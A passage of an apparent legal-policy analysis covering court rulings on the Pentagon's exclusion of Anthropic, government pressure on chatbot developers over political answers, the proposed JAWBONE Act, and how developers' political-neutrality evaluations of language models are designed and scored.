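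Her due-process ruling depended on a government mistake that Anthropic could have corrected. Michael's main fear was that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Officials could have learned this before announcing the ban if they had asked.

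Lin also ruled that the designation was arbitrary. The government's conduct fits poorly with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and the government later discussed how to use the company's Mythos model for sensitive work.

According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), Judge Lin rejected only a separation-of-powers claim and claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She also wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling does not require it to buy Claude again.

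*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government. The criticism is fair for the Pentagon's own systems, but it does little to justify a ban that also covered civilian agencies.

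### Why the D.C. Circuit found no causal link

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious adverse action. But he could "discern no causal connection between the two", as quoted in *Reason*.

Katsas's main evidence was the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, because most of Hegseth's post was about access to Claude and about "how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

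Katsas held that the government need not prove a bad motive under the 2018 law. A risk exists if somebody may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. This answers part of Lin's reasoning, since a company that cannot alter a deployed model can still alter the next one. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its materials on March 19, and Hegseth had considered the company's reply before refusing on June 3 to change his mind.

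The strongest support for Katsas's view of causation is Hegseth's ultimatum. On February 24 he told Anthropic that he would make the designation if it did not accept the term, and three days later he did. Lin wrote that the government had effectively conceded that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation, because it now says it fears hidden changes to the model. That inference seems weak, since a fear that government lawyers described months later does not show that Hegseth would have gone back on his offer.

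The strongest evidence against Katsas's view is Michael's memo, in which a senior official cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to distrust the company. The timeline is also less decisive than Katsas suggests. In his February 26 statement, Amodei both refused a term and publicly criticized the government, so the punishment a day later could have been for either or both.

When the government has mixed motives, the burden of proof can decide the case. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. He was also reviewing a narrower measure, so his conclusion is easier to defend than it would be for Trump's ban on all federal use.

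### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent on the statute and did not address the First Amendment. Congress listed "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", so she read it to cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. According to Bot Mutiny, she did not think Congress meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat itself.

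This matters for neutrality because Michael also warned in his memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases". Under the majority's reading, a future defence secretary could argue that a vendor manipulates its model by training it to avoid certain political statements, even if the vendor is open about it. The Pentagon would still have to identify a national security risk, and a slanted answer about gun control is not obviously one. Henderson's reading would exclude that argument from the start.

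On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that the Pentagon unlawfully skipped advance notice, that due process required a chance to respond first, and that the majority overlooked direct evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's own words. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports Anthropic on the statute, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own discussions pointed to different threats.

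By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse's reason is that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, both the exclusion under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling against the other measures remain in force.

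### The orders against law firms

The law-firm cases of 2025 were easier because the government could not cite a contract term that the firms had refused. That spring Trump signed executive orders against several large firms whose clients or lawyers he objected to. The order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, suspended its employees' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings, and made government contractors disclose any business they did with the firm.

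Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued separately. In May and June 2025, four different judges in Washington ruled that the orders against the firms violated the First Amendment. The government appealed all four rulings to the D.C. Circuit. Other firms settled. Trump withdrew his order against Paul Weiss after the firm promised, among other things, $40 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported.

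Trump had listed the firms' past cases and associations in the orders, so the judges did not have to infer his motive from insults and dates. Katsas's reasoning would not have helped the government in those cases, because the firms had not refused any term their federal clients needed. But the disclosure rule resembles Hegseth's instruction to military contractors. In both cases, officials used the government's purchasing power over other companies to isolate a firm they disliked, which is hard to explain as a choice about what to buy.

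An AI vendor that loses its contracts after criticising the president, without refusing anything, is in much the same position as the firms. If it has also refused a neutrality clause, the government has a stronger defence, though that defence may still fail.

### When the refused term is itself about speech

The government's lawyers would give such a vendor the same answer Katsas gave Anthropic, that it lost the work because it rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions. That answer is usually enough when the term is a delivery date or a warranty. It is also a serious argument when the term is "all lawful uses", which concerns what the customer may do with the product.

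Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Refusing a contract term, even on principle, is not speech, but a company that objects to creating made-to-order expression may have a claim under *303 Creative*, the wedding-website case. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, thinks Anthropic probably had such a claim. It would have been hard to win, because Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, so deleting them would not by itself have changed anything Claude wrote.

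A neutrality clause does change what a model writes, so a vendor that refuses it is deciding what to say. If the First Amendment protects that decision, Katsas's answer hurts the government, because an agency that says it excluded the vendor for refusing admits the causal link that he could not find in Anthropic's case.

The argument depends on a court treating the model's answers, or at least the vendor's instructions to it, as the vendor's speech. It is also weak against the narrow version of Sample C, which the government may require as a condition of the contract. Lorie Smith, the designer in *303 Creative*, could refuse to make a website, but customers did not have to pay her for work she refused to do.

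Suppose a vendor refuses the broad version of Sample C for a veterans' benefits chatbot and publicly calls it censorship. What happens next could take several forms:

- The department buys a competitor's chatbot. The vendor has almost no retaliation claim, and its real complaint is about the clause.
- The department also cancels the vendor's separate contract for software that detects billing fraud. The chatbot clause served no purpose there, so *Umbehr* gives the vendor a good claim unless the department has some independent reason.
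- The president bans the vendor from all federal work and tells contractors to stop dealing with it. This closely resembles the measures Lin struck down, and the government would have trouble naming a danger that only a ban of that size could prevent.

The two Anthropic rulings would probably matter most to the cancelled fraud contract. The department could argue, following Katsas, that a vendor that rejects important terms is an unreliable partner. That argument was plausible when the Pentagon feared losing a tool during a war, but it is much less plausible for billing software that works well and whose task doesn't involve politics.

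Vendors may decide not to test these limits. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. A vendor that wants to object publicly should first give the agency its written reasons for rejecting the clause and offer a separate neutral version of its model. If the agency then cancels unrelated work only after the vendor's criticism appears in the press, a court will more easily tell whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the cancellation.

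## Informal pressure and investigations

A developer that never bids for government work can still hear from officials who dislike its chatbot's politics. A letter like Sample D's imposes no rule that the developer could challenge on its face. The developer may have no legal complaint at all, because officials are free to criticise a company and urge it to change. They violate the First Amendment only when they use the power of the state to punish or suppress speech. Lawyers distinguish between persuasion and coercion, and an official with enforcement powers can easily move from one to the other in a single letter.

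### How courts recognise a threat

The oldest leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission listed publications it considered bad for young people and sent the lists to a book distributor on official stationery. The notices mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions and said the local police had the lists too. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped circulating the books, and the publishers sued.

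The commission replied that it was only giving advice and had no power to punish anyone. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers. The distributor had reasonably understood the notices, which were "phrased virtually as orders", as threats of prosecution, so its cooperation was not voluntary.

The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied this reasoning to insurance. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers and banks. The department had found that a policy the NRA promoted to gun owners illegally covered intentional crimes. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London in February 2018, about two weeks after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. She allegedly told them that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she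 wrote to insurers and banks, encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid fines totalling $13.3 million and promised not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programmes, even lawful ones.

The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. They approved four factors that lower courts had been using:

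- the official's tone and choice of words;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the message refers to adverse consequences.

No factor is decisive. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned judges not to treat the list as a formula, and the appeals court's mistake shows why. It looked at Vullo's letters separately, found them polite, and ruled for her. Read together with what she had allegedly said in private to Lloyd's, they looked much more like a threat. Courts must decide whether somebody could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

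Two other points in the opinion are useful to AI companies. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, so it did not matter that Vullo had promised to overlook violations rather than prosecute them. It also did not help her that the NRA's insurance was illegal, because she could pursue the violations but not in order to silence the NRA. Consumer-protection law is so broad that an attorney general can cite a plausible legal reason for almost any letter about a chatbot, but after *Vullo* that reason is not a complete defence.

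Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned in a concurrence that, because law enforcement is coercive by nature, a plaintiff must prove not only coercion but also how it violated someone's right to speak. She distinguished censorship, such as forcing a bookseller to withdraw a book, from retaliation against a speaker afterwards. An official who makes a developer remove an opinion from its chatbot is closer to censorship, while one who investigates the developer over the chatbot's past answers is closer to retaliation, which requires the developer to prove the official's motive.

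The NRA established the principle but lost its claim for damages against Vullo. In July 2025 the appeals court granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (Mealey's, 2025) quotes the court's reason, a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against a business partner and infringing the NRA's speech. On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. That reasoning would be harder to use for an official who threatens a developer directly over its chatbot's answers, because no third party is involved.

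### Tracing a change to an official

Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court considered a much larger pressure campaign in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) but did not decide whether it was lawful. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Biden administration officials had pushed social media companies to remove posts they considered false. A White House official told Facebook that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". Other officials publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and the lower courts ordered several agencies to stop.

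The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Facebook, Twitter and other companies, which the plaintiffs had not sued, had removed their posts. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that a specific official had pressed a specific platform about a topic, and that the platform had then suppressed a specific plaintiff's speech on that topic.

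The rule is hard to satisfy because companies also make decisions for their own reasons. Facebook had expanded its policy on Covid misinformation before White House officials began contacting it. Jill Hines, a health activist from Louisiana, had the best evidence of any plaintiff, but Facebook had started restricting her pages in October 2020, when Donald Trump was still president. She also wanted an order covering officials' future conduct, but the White House had mostly stopped pressing Facebook by the time she sued in August 2022. Even if Facebook was still applying policies it had adopted under pressure, ordering officials to leave it alone would not have made it drop them.

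Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought Hines had easily shown enough to sue. He warned that the two decisions would teach officials that a coercive campaign may succeed if carried out "with enough sophistication". He described the incentive fairly, whatever one thinks of the evidence about Hines. Officials who complain often and vaguely to companies that already partly agree with them are much harder to sue than an official who offers a deal in a meeting, as Vullo allegedly did.

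### Why chatbot users would struggle to prove pressure

Facebook sent Hines warnings, so she at least knew it had acted against her, but a chatbot's users get no notice when a developer changes how it answers.

Suppose a chatbot ranks a president last on Monday, a governor complains on Tuesday, and by Friday the chatbot ranks the president third. The company may have edited the system prompt after a call from the governor's office. It may have released an update that it had planned for months. Or it may have changed nothing, since a model can give different answers to the same question. A researcher who asked the question several hundred times on each day could rule out chance, but could not tell whether the company had responded to the call or released a planned update. The evidence for that is in the company's emails and training records, which plaintiffs normally obtain only after a judge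 lets the case go forward. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed even with a record of more than 26,000 pages.

Retraining also makes the harm hard to undo. A court order that stops the governor from pressuring the developer does not restore an opinion already trained out of the model. A change to the system prompt is easier to reverse, but the developer is free to keep it.

Users might rely on their right to receive information, an argument developers also prefer to make in court. In *Murthy* the Supreme Court called one version of this argument "startlingly broad", because it would let every social media user sue over the removal of anyone else's posts. A listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. Chatbot users have a somewhat stronger case, since each answer is written for the person who asked. A teacher who used a chatbot every week to prepare lessons on the presidency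 could point to her own conversations, but she would still have to prove who caused the chatbot's answers to change.

The developer can avoid nearly all of these problems by suing in its own name. It knows which official called and what its engineers did next, but it may not care enough to sue. In *Vullo* the justices quoted a brief by First Amendment scholars, who observed that intermediaries are often "less invested in the speaker's message" and so less willing to anger a regulator. Developers may be even less invested in many of their chatbots' opinions, which nobody at the company wrote or would miss, so informal pressure is likely to work best on those answers.

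### How the Missouri lawsuit ended

*Murthy* went back to the trial court under its original name, *Missouri v. Biden*. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the government no longer wanted to defend what Biden's officials had done. The parties settled on March 23, 2026, and Judge Terry Doughty signed the agreement, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana is narrow and lasts ten years. It bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' own protected posts. They also may not dictate or veto those companies' moderation decisions, but they may still tell a platform that a post is wrong. If an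 agency breaks the agreement, the judge can do little more than order it to retract the offending statement.

The list includes no AI companies, and the agreement does not bind the White House or the FTC. The parties agreed that "modern technology does not alter" the government's duty to obey the First Amendment. An AI developer can quote that statement but has no right to enforce it.

DiResta (2026) points out in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* that the decree contains no finding that the Biden administration censored people and expressly disclaims any admission. Politicians have nonetheless described it as proof of censorship. In her view, the government had in effect come to want to lose. The administration that agreed to the decree also settled a similar suit by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire in April, with broader limits on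 the State Department, and in May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in a third case, *Berenson v. Biden*. None of the three settlements established where persuasion becomes coercion, so *Vullo* remains the best guide.

### Pressure on AI companies

Republicans in Congress have accused the Biden administration of pressuring AI companies to censor speech, as it allegedly did with social media companies. On March 13, 2025, Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta. MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) describes an inquiry into whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" the companies to censor speech. The request covered about five years of communications on subjects such as "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House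 GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The use of those terms is, by itself, little evidence of unlawful pressure. An official may ask a company to stop its hiring software from rejecting women without trying to change what its chatbot says about feminism, and even a request about the chatbot is lawful if no threat comes with it.

Four months later, pressure came from the right. A conservative media group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, and one refused to answer. In a letter to Microsoft dated July 9, Bailey (2025), then Missouri's attorney general, objected to the low rankings because Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem and has Jewish relatives. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also received letters. If three chatbots ranked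 Trump last, as Bailey wrote, at least one of the four companies had a chatbot that did not.

The letter asks for "voluntary compliance" with four requests. Two are questions about whether Microsoft's algorithms disfavour people for their politics. The others ask for all documents on how Microsoft suppresses particular inputs, and on the training data, weighting and design behind Trump's ranking. The letter also says Microsoft's conduct falls "squarely within my authority" under Missouri's consumer-protection law, on the theory that the company deceives customers who expect facts. It suggests that Microsoft could lose the federal immunity for "neutral publishers" if its answers are biased. Section 230, the law that grants this immunity, does not require neutrality.

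Bailey treated the ranking as a mistake about "objective historical facts". The embassy's move is a fact, but how to weigh it against a president's other words and actions is a matter of opinion. His office had just spent three years suing federal officials for pressing technology companies over what was true, and he cited that lawsuit in the letter as a reason for his concern. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls his complaint "related but logically opposite" to Jordan's, since Jordan objected that officials had pushed companies to censor AI and Bailey objected that the companies had not restrained it enough.

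In March 2026 Jordan reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that his committee's subpoenas cover their communications with the European Commission and other "foreign censors", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). A developer that lets European officials influence its chatbot's answers may therefore have to explain this to the committee.

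An AI company that feels threatened by a congressional committee has few options in court. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects legislators' official acts, and in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) the Supreme Court applied it to block a group's lawsuit over a committee's subpoena. The clause does not protect state attorneys general or federal agencies.

### When the investigation is the punishment

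A formal investigation can be expensive for its target even if it finds nothing. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) is the most useful recent case on whether the target can stop an investigation.

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. By late 2024 federal courts had blocked both states' demands as probable retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The agency sought twenty categories of material, including budgets and the methods Media Matters uses to evaluate news sources. Federal law requires the FTC to explain the suspected violation in such a demand, but it did not.

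A trial judge blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025, and in October the appeals court voted two to one against lifting her order during the appeal. The FTC argued that Media Matters had sued too early. The FTC's demands carry no penalty until it asks a court to enforce them, and recipients must normally wait until then to challenge them. The majority made an exception because the harm had already begun. Media Matters had shown that other groups had stopped working with it and that it was holding back from some reporting on the FTC.

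The FTC disputed only the causal link in the retaliation claim. The majority relied on the earlier demands and on officials' statements. Before Andrew Ferguson became the agency's chair, he spoke of standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts. He later hired senior staff who had insulted Media Matters, including one who had called it "scum of the earth". *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that Judge Justin Walker dissented and described the evidence as "sparse". The majority itself called the facts unique and warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles".

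The FTC withdrew its data demand to Media Matters in April 2026, along with demands to two other groups that rate or track online information. By then, it had settled related claims against advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). In a settlement with Media Matters announced on May 4, the agency also promised not to send a comparable demand, according to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters for America*.

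The question of when a target can sue may remain important after the case ends. That spring the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that had gone to federal court over a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general. Media Matters argued that the decision confirmed its own right to sue before enforcement (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

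A developer under investigation over its chatbot's politics therefore has reason to record the damage as it happens. If its engineers stop writing frankly about political bias because an official might demand their emails, that is the kind of evidence that persuaded the D.C. Circuit. Motive will be harder to prove, because few officials are as outspoken as the ones in this case, and the two courts that heard Anthropic's claims disagreed about causation even after cabinet-level insults.

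### Sample D as a request and as a threat

Sample D's letter can be mild or severe. In the mild version, the attorney general writes, "Please explain how your chatbot arrives at its answers about the president." The severe version adds, "If it still ranks him last in 30 days, this office will sue for $5 million in penalties." Missouri's letter falls between the two in severity.

| Factor | Bare request | Missouri's letter | Threatened penalty |
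|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Neutral question | Accuses the chatbot of open bias but asks for "voluntary compliance" | Ultimatum |
| Power over the recipient | Can sue under consumer-protection law | Same, and says so | Same, and promises to use it |
| How the recipient takes it | Sends a short reply | Depends on the company | Changes the answers within a week |
| Consequences mentioned | None | Hints at enforcement and loss of immunity | $5 million lawsuit |

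The request alone is probably lawful. The attorney general has power over the company, but if that were enough to make a request unlawful, no regulator could ask a question. A nervous company might change its chatbot anyway, and its reaction would be evidence of a threat. But the test is what a reasonable recipient would have understood, and a reasonable recipient could answer this letter and carry on as before. The result could change if the attorney general had sued a rival over the same ranking the week before, or had phoned the chief executive to say what answer he preferred. A court would then have to read the letter in that context, as the Supreme Court did with Vullo's letters.

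The version with the penalty is coercive on every factor. By the attorney general's own wording, the lawsuit goes away if the president's ranking improves, which undermines the defense he will offer, that he is enforcing the law against deception. He could lawfully write instead: "You advertise that you never instruct your chatbot about politicians, and your system prompt shows that you do. Withdraw the claim or we will sue." That is also a threat, but it targets a false advertisement and does not demand a change in the ranking.

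Missouri's letter is closer to the second version than its polite request suggests. In it, Missouri names the statute, complains about one president's ranking, and demands internal records on how the model produced that ranking. In Missouri's favour, the letter does not tell Microsoft to change an answer and sets no penalty for failing to respond. A judge could reasonably rule either way on those facts, and a recipient that filed the letter away without responding would have trouble showing any harm.

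A company that did change its chatbot would have better evidence of coercion, but to use it, the company would have to admit publicly that it altered political answers to please an official, and many would rather say nothing. A developer that intends to resist can reply in writing that it will answer questions but not change the ranking, and then see whether the attorney general drops the subject. All of this depends on the court treating the chatbot's answers, or at least the company's instructions behind them, as protected speech.

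### A bill against jawboning

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make such lawsuits easier. Roll Call reports that Cruz first announced the idea as part of a plan for light regulation of AI. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* explains that the bill would cover pressure on providers of AI systems such as chatbots, as well as on social media companies and broadcasters, if the aim is to add, alter or remove information or "generated speech". Victims could sue even if the coercion failed. They could also claim damages, whereas current law offers them only an order against future violations, according to Engadget's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to fight government censorship*. Agencies would have to disclose some of their communications with the companies.

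In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Wyden says that ordinary Americans "can't count on those companies to stand up to government jawboning". The disclosure rule may help chatbot users more than the right to sue, since it could reveal which official asked for what and when. Liability for attempts would mostly help developers, because a developer that spends money responding to a threat has suffered an injury even if it changes nothing. A user whose chatbot never changed has not been injured, and Congress cannot waive the constitutional rule that a plaintiff must have an injury.

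The bill would not apply to Sample D's letter, which comes from a state. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* describes the bill as creating claims against federal agencies and officials. The developer would have to rely on the older civil-rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1983, which allows damages against state officials but lets them claim the immunity that protected Vullo.

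## Testing a model for neutrality and writing a rule clear enough to enforce

An attorney general who sues over a chatbot's ranking of presidents, or an agency that cancels a contract over a slanted answer, has to prove that the model was not neutral. The developer also needs to have known in advance what counted as neutral. Both require a definition of neutrality, and no definition is universally accepted. When Anthropic published its own test of Claude, it conceded that there was "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

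### Four definitions of a neutral answer

Suppose a user asks, "Should voters have to show photo ID?" The question is partly about values and partly about facts. Impersonation at polling stations is very rare, though supporters of ID laws often say that the laws prevent fraud. The economists Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons compared turnout across states from 2008 to 2018 and found that the laws had no significant effect, contrary to opponents' frequent claim that they keep people from voting. People define neutrality in at least four ways, and each calls for a different answer.

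| Definition | A neutral model would | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored prompts | Write equally long and careful essays for and against photo ID when asked for each | Two equally misleading essays pass |
| Refusal to take sides | Set out the arguments without a recommendation, or decline to answer | A model that refuses everything passes |
| Balance in proportion to evidence | Report both research findings as firmly as the studies allow | Somebody has to decide which evidence counts, and evidence cannot settle the question of values |
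| Approval by people who disagree | Give the answer that supporters and opponents of ID laws both rate highly | Both sides may prefer an answer without the finding they dislike |

Developers mostly test for neutrality with mirrored prompts, which make the same request from opposing political sides, or with a checklist of biased behaviour. Mirrored prompts are practical because the grader only has to compare two essays, not decide who is right. Definitions of neutrality conflict on whether a model may refuse to discuss a topic. OpenAI's test counts a refusal without a good reason as a form of bias, so a model that never discusses voter ID could satisfy a cautious official but fail that test.

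The two Unbiased AI Principles can also conflict. A truthful answer about whether human activity is warming the climate can look partisan, whereas a truthful answer about photo ID also looks balanced because the research includes findings inconvenient for each side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. An agency could avoid most of this conflict by putting facts first and requiring neutrality only on questions of value, but Trump's order does not rank its two principles.

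### Approval by people who disagree

Stray and colleagues give the last definition in the table a mathematical form. For each answer, let *s₁* be the average approval among people on one side of an issue and *s₂* the average on the other side, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard every answer that some other answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. Of the remaining answers, called the Pareto frontier, the neutral one is the answer with the smallest gap, |*s₁* − *s₂*|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

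To test this, they chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts. The wording ranged from neutral to strongly charged. Five leading models answered every question. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans each gave their positions on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

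| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it was on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

The balanced answers came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. People preferred one-sided answers they agreed with, giving them an approval of about 0.75, but balance lowered approval by less than 10% on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant complained that "There are not two sides of this coin" in response to a balanced answer on school vouchers.

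Grok's average gap was only 0.01, but liberals preferred its answers on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leanings largely cancelled out in the average. A law that limited only the average gap would therefore allow a model that takes a side on many issues.

The study is good evidence about how models compare, but not about any single answer, because participants made 29,736 assessments of 1,600 answers, or only about 19 per answer. Sample A would need evidence about single answers, since it imposes its fine one answer at a time. The study also left out purely factual disputes, and people may approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push models towards accuracy, but they have not yet tested this.

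In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers that 24 models had given to 30 political questions, and asked which party, if any, each answer favoured. Respondents thought most of the models leaned left, and even Democrats tended to agree. Instructing the models to be neutral could reduce this perceived slant. Such surveys measure something closer to what legislators usually mean by bias, but an answer can seem neutral because it lacks substance. Perceived slant also depends on the audience. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with strong opinions see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, a pattern known as the hostile media effect. A court would therefore want to know who rated the answers before relying on the ratings.

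### What the developers' tests measure

Anthropic's test for political bias contains 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse). Another AI model grades each pair of answers for even-handedness. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused to answer.

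The headline score is the percentage of pairs that the grader passed. The grader estimates the probability that a pair is even-handed, and Anthropic converts this into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, so a pair that barely passed counts as much as a flawless one. In November 2025, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, but ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two newer Claude models scored 95% and 96% in April 2026. These scores are too close to rank, because even with all 1,350 pairs, chance could move each one by about one percentage point in either direction.

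The result of a neutrality test can also depend on which model grades it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares grades from Claude with grades from GPT-5. The two models disagreed about some pairs of answers, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the answers matched in substance and presentation. Because graders with the same instructions can disagree, a vendor whose contract depends on the result will want to know which one the agency uses.

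OpenAI did not use mirrored pairs. Its October 2025 test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
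- refusing without a good reason.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so they would fail a legal standard that required a score of zero. The test covers only American English and leaves out web search. OpenAI wrote the standard, the questions and the reference answers, and used its own model to grade the responses.

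OpenAI separately estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias, partly because most questions aren't about politics. But if a chatbot wrote a billion answers a day and 0.01% of them favoured a party, that would be 100,000 answers, and Sample A's fines would come to $1 billion a day.

The wording of the questions affects all of these results. OpenAI's models were close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. Stray and colleagues also found lower approval for answers to charged questions. An official who wanted a model to fail could therefore write more emotionally charged questions.

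A well-designed test can prove a pattern, such as a model refusing one party's requests three times as often as the other's, but not that anyone intended it. A government that accuses a developer of having "intentionally encoded" a judgment therefore needs documents, such as a system prompt or the instructions to the people who rated answers during training.

A score also applies only to the version tested. Anthropic includes its neutrality instructions in every conversation on Claude.ai, but an agency that accesses the same model another way may use a different system prompt and get different answers.

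### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

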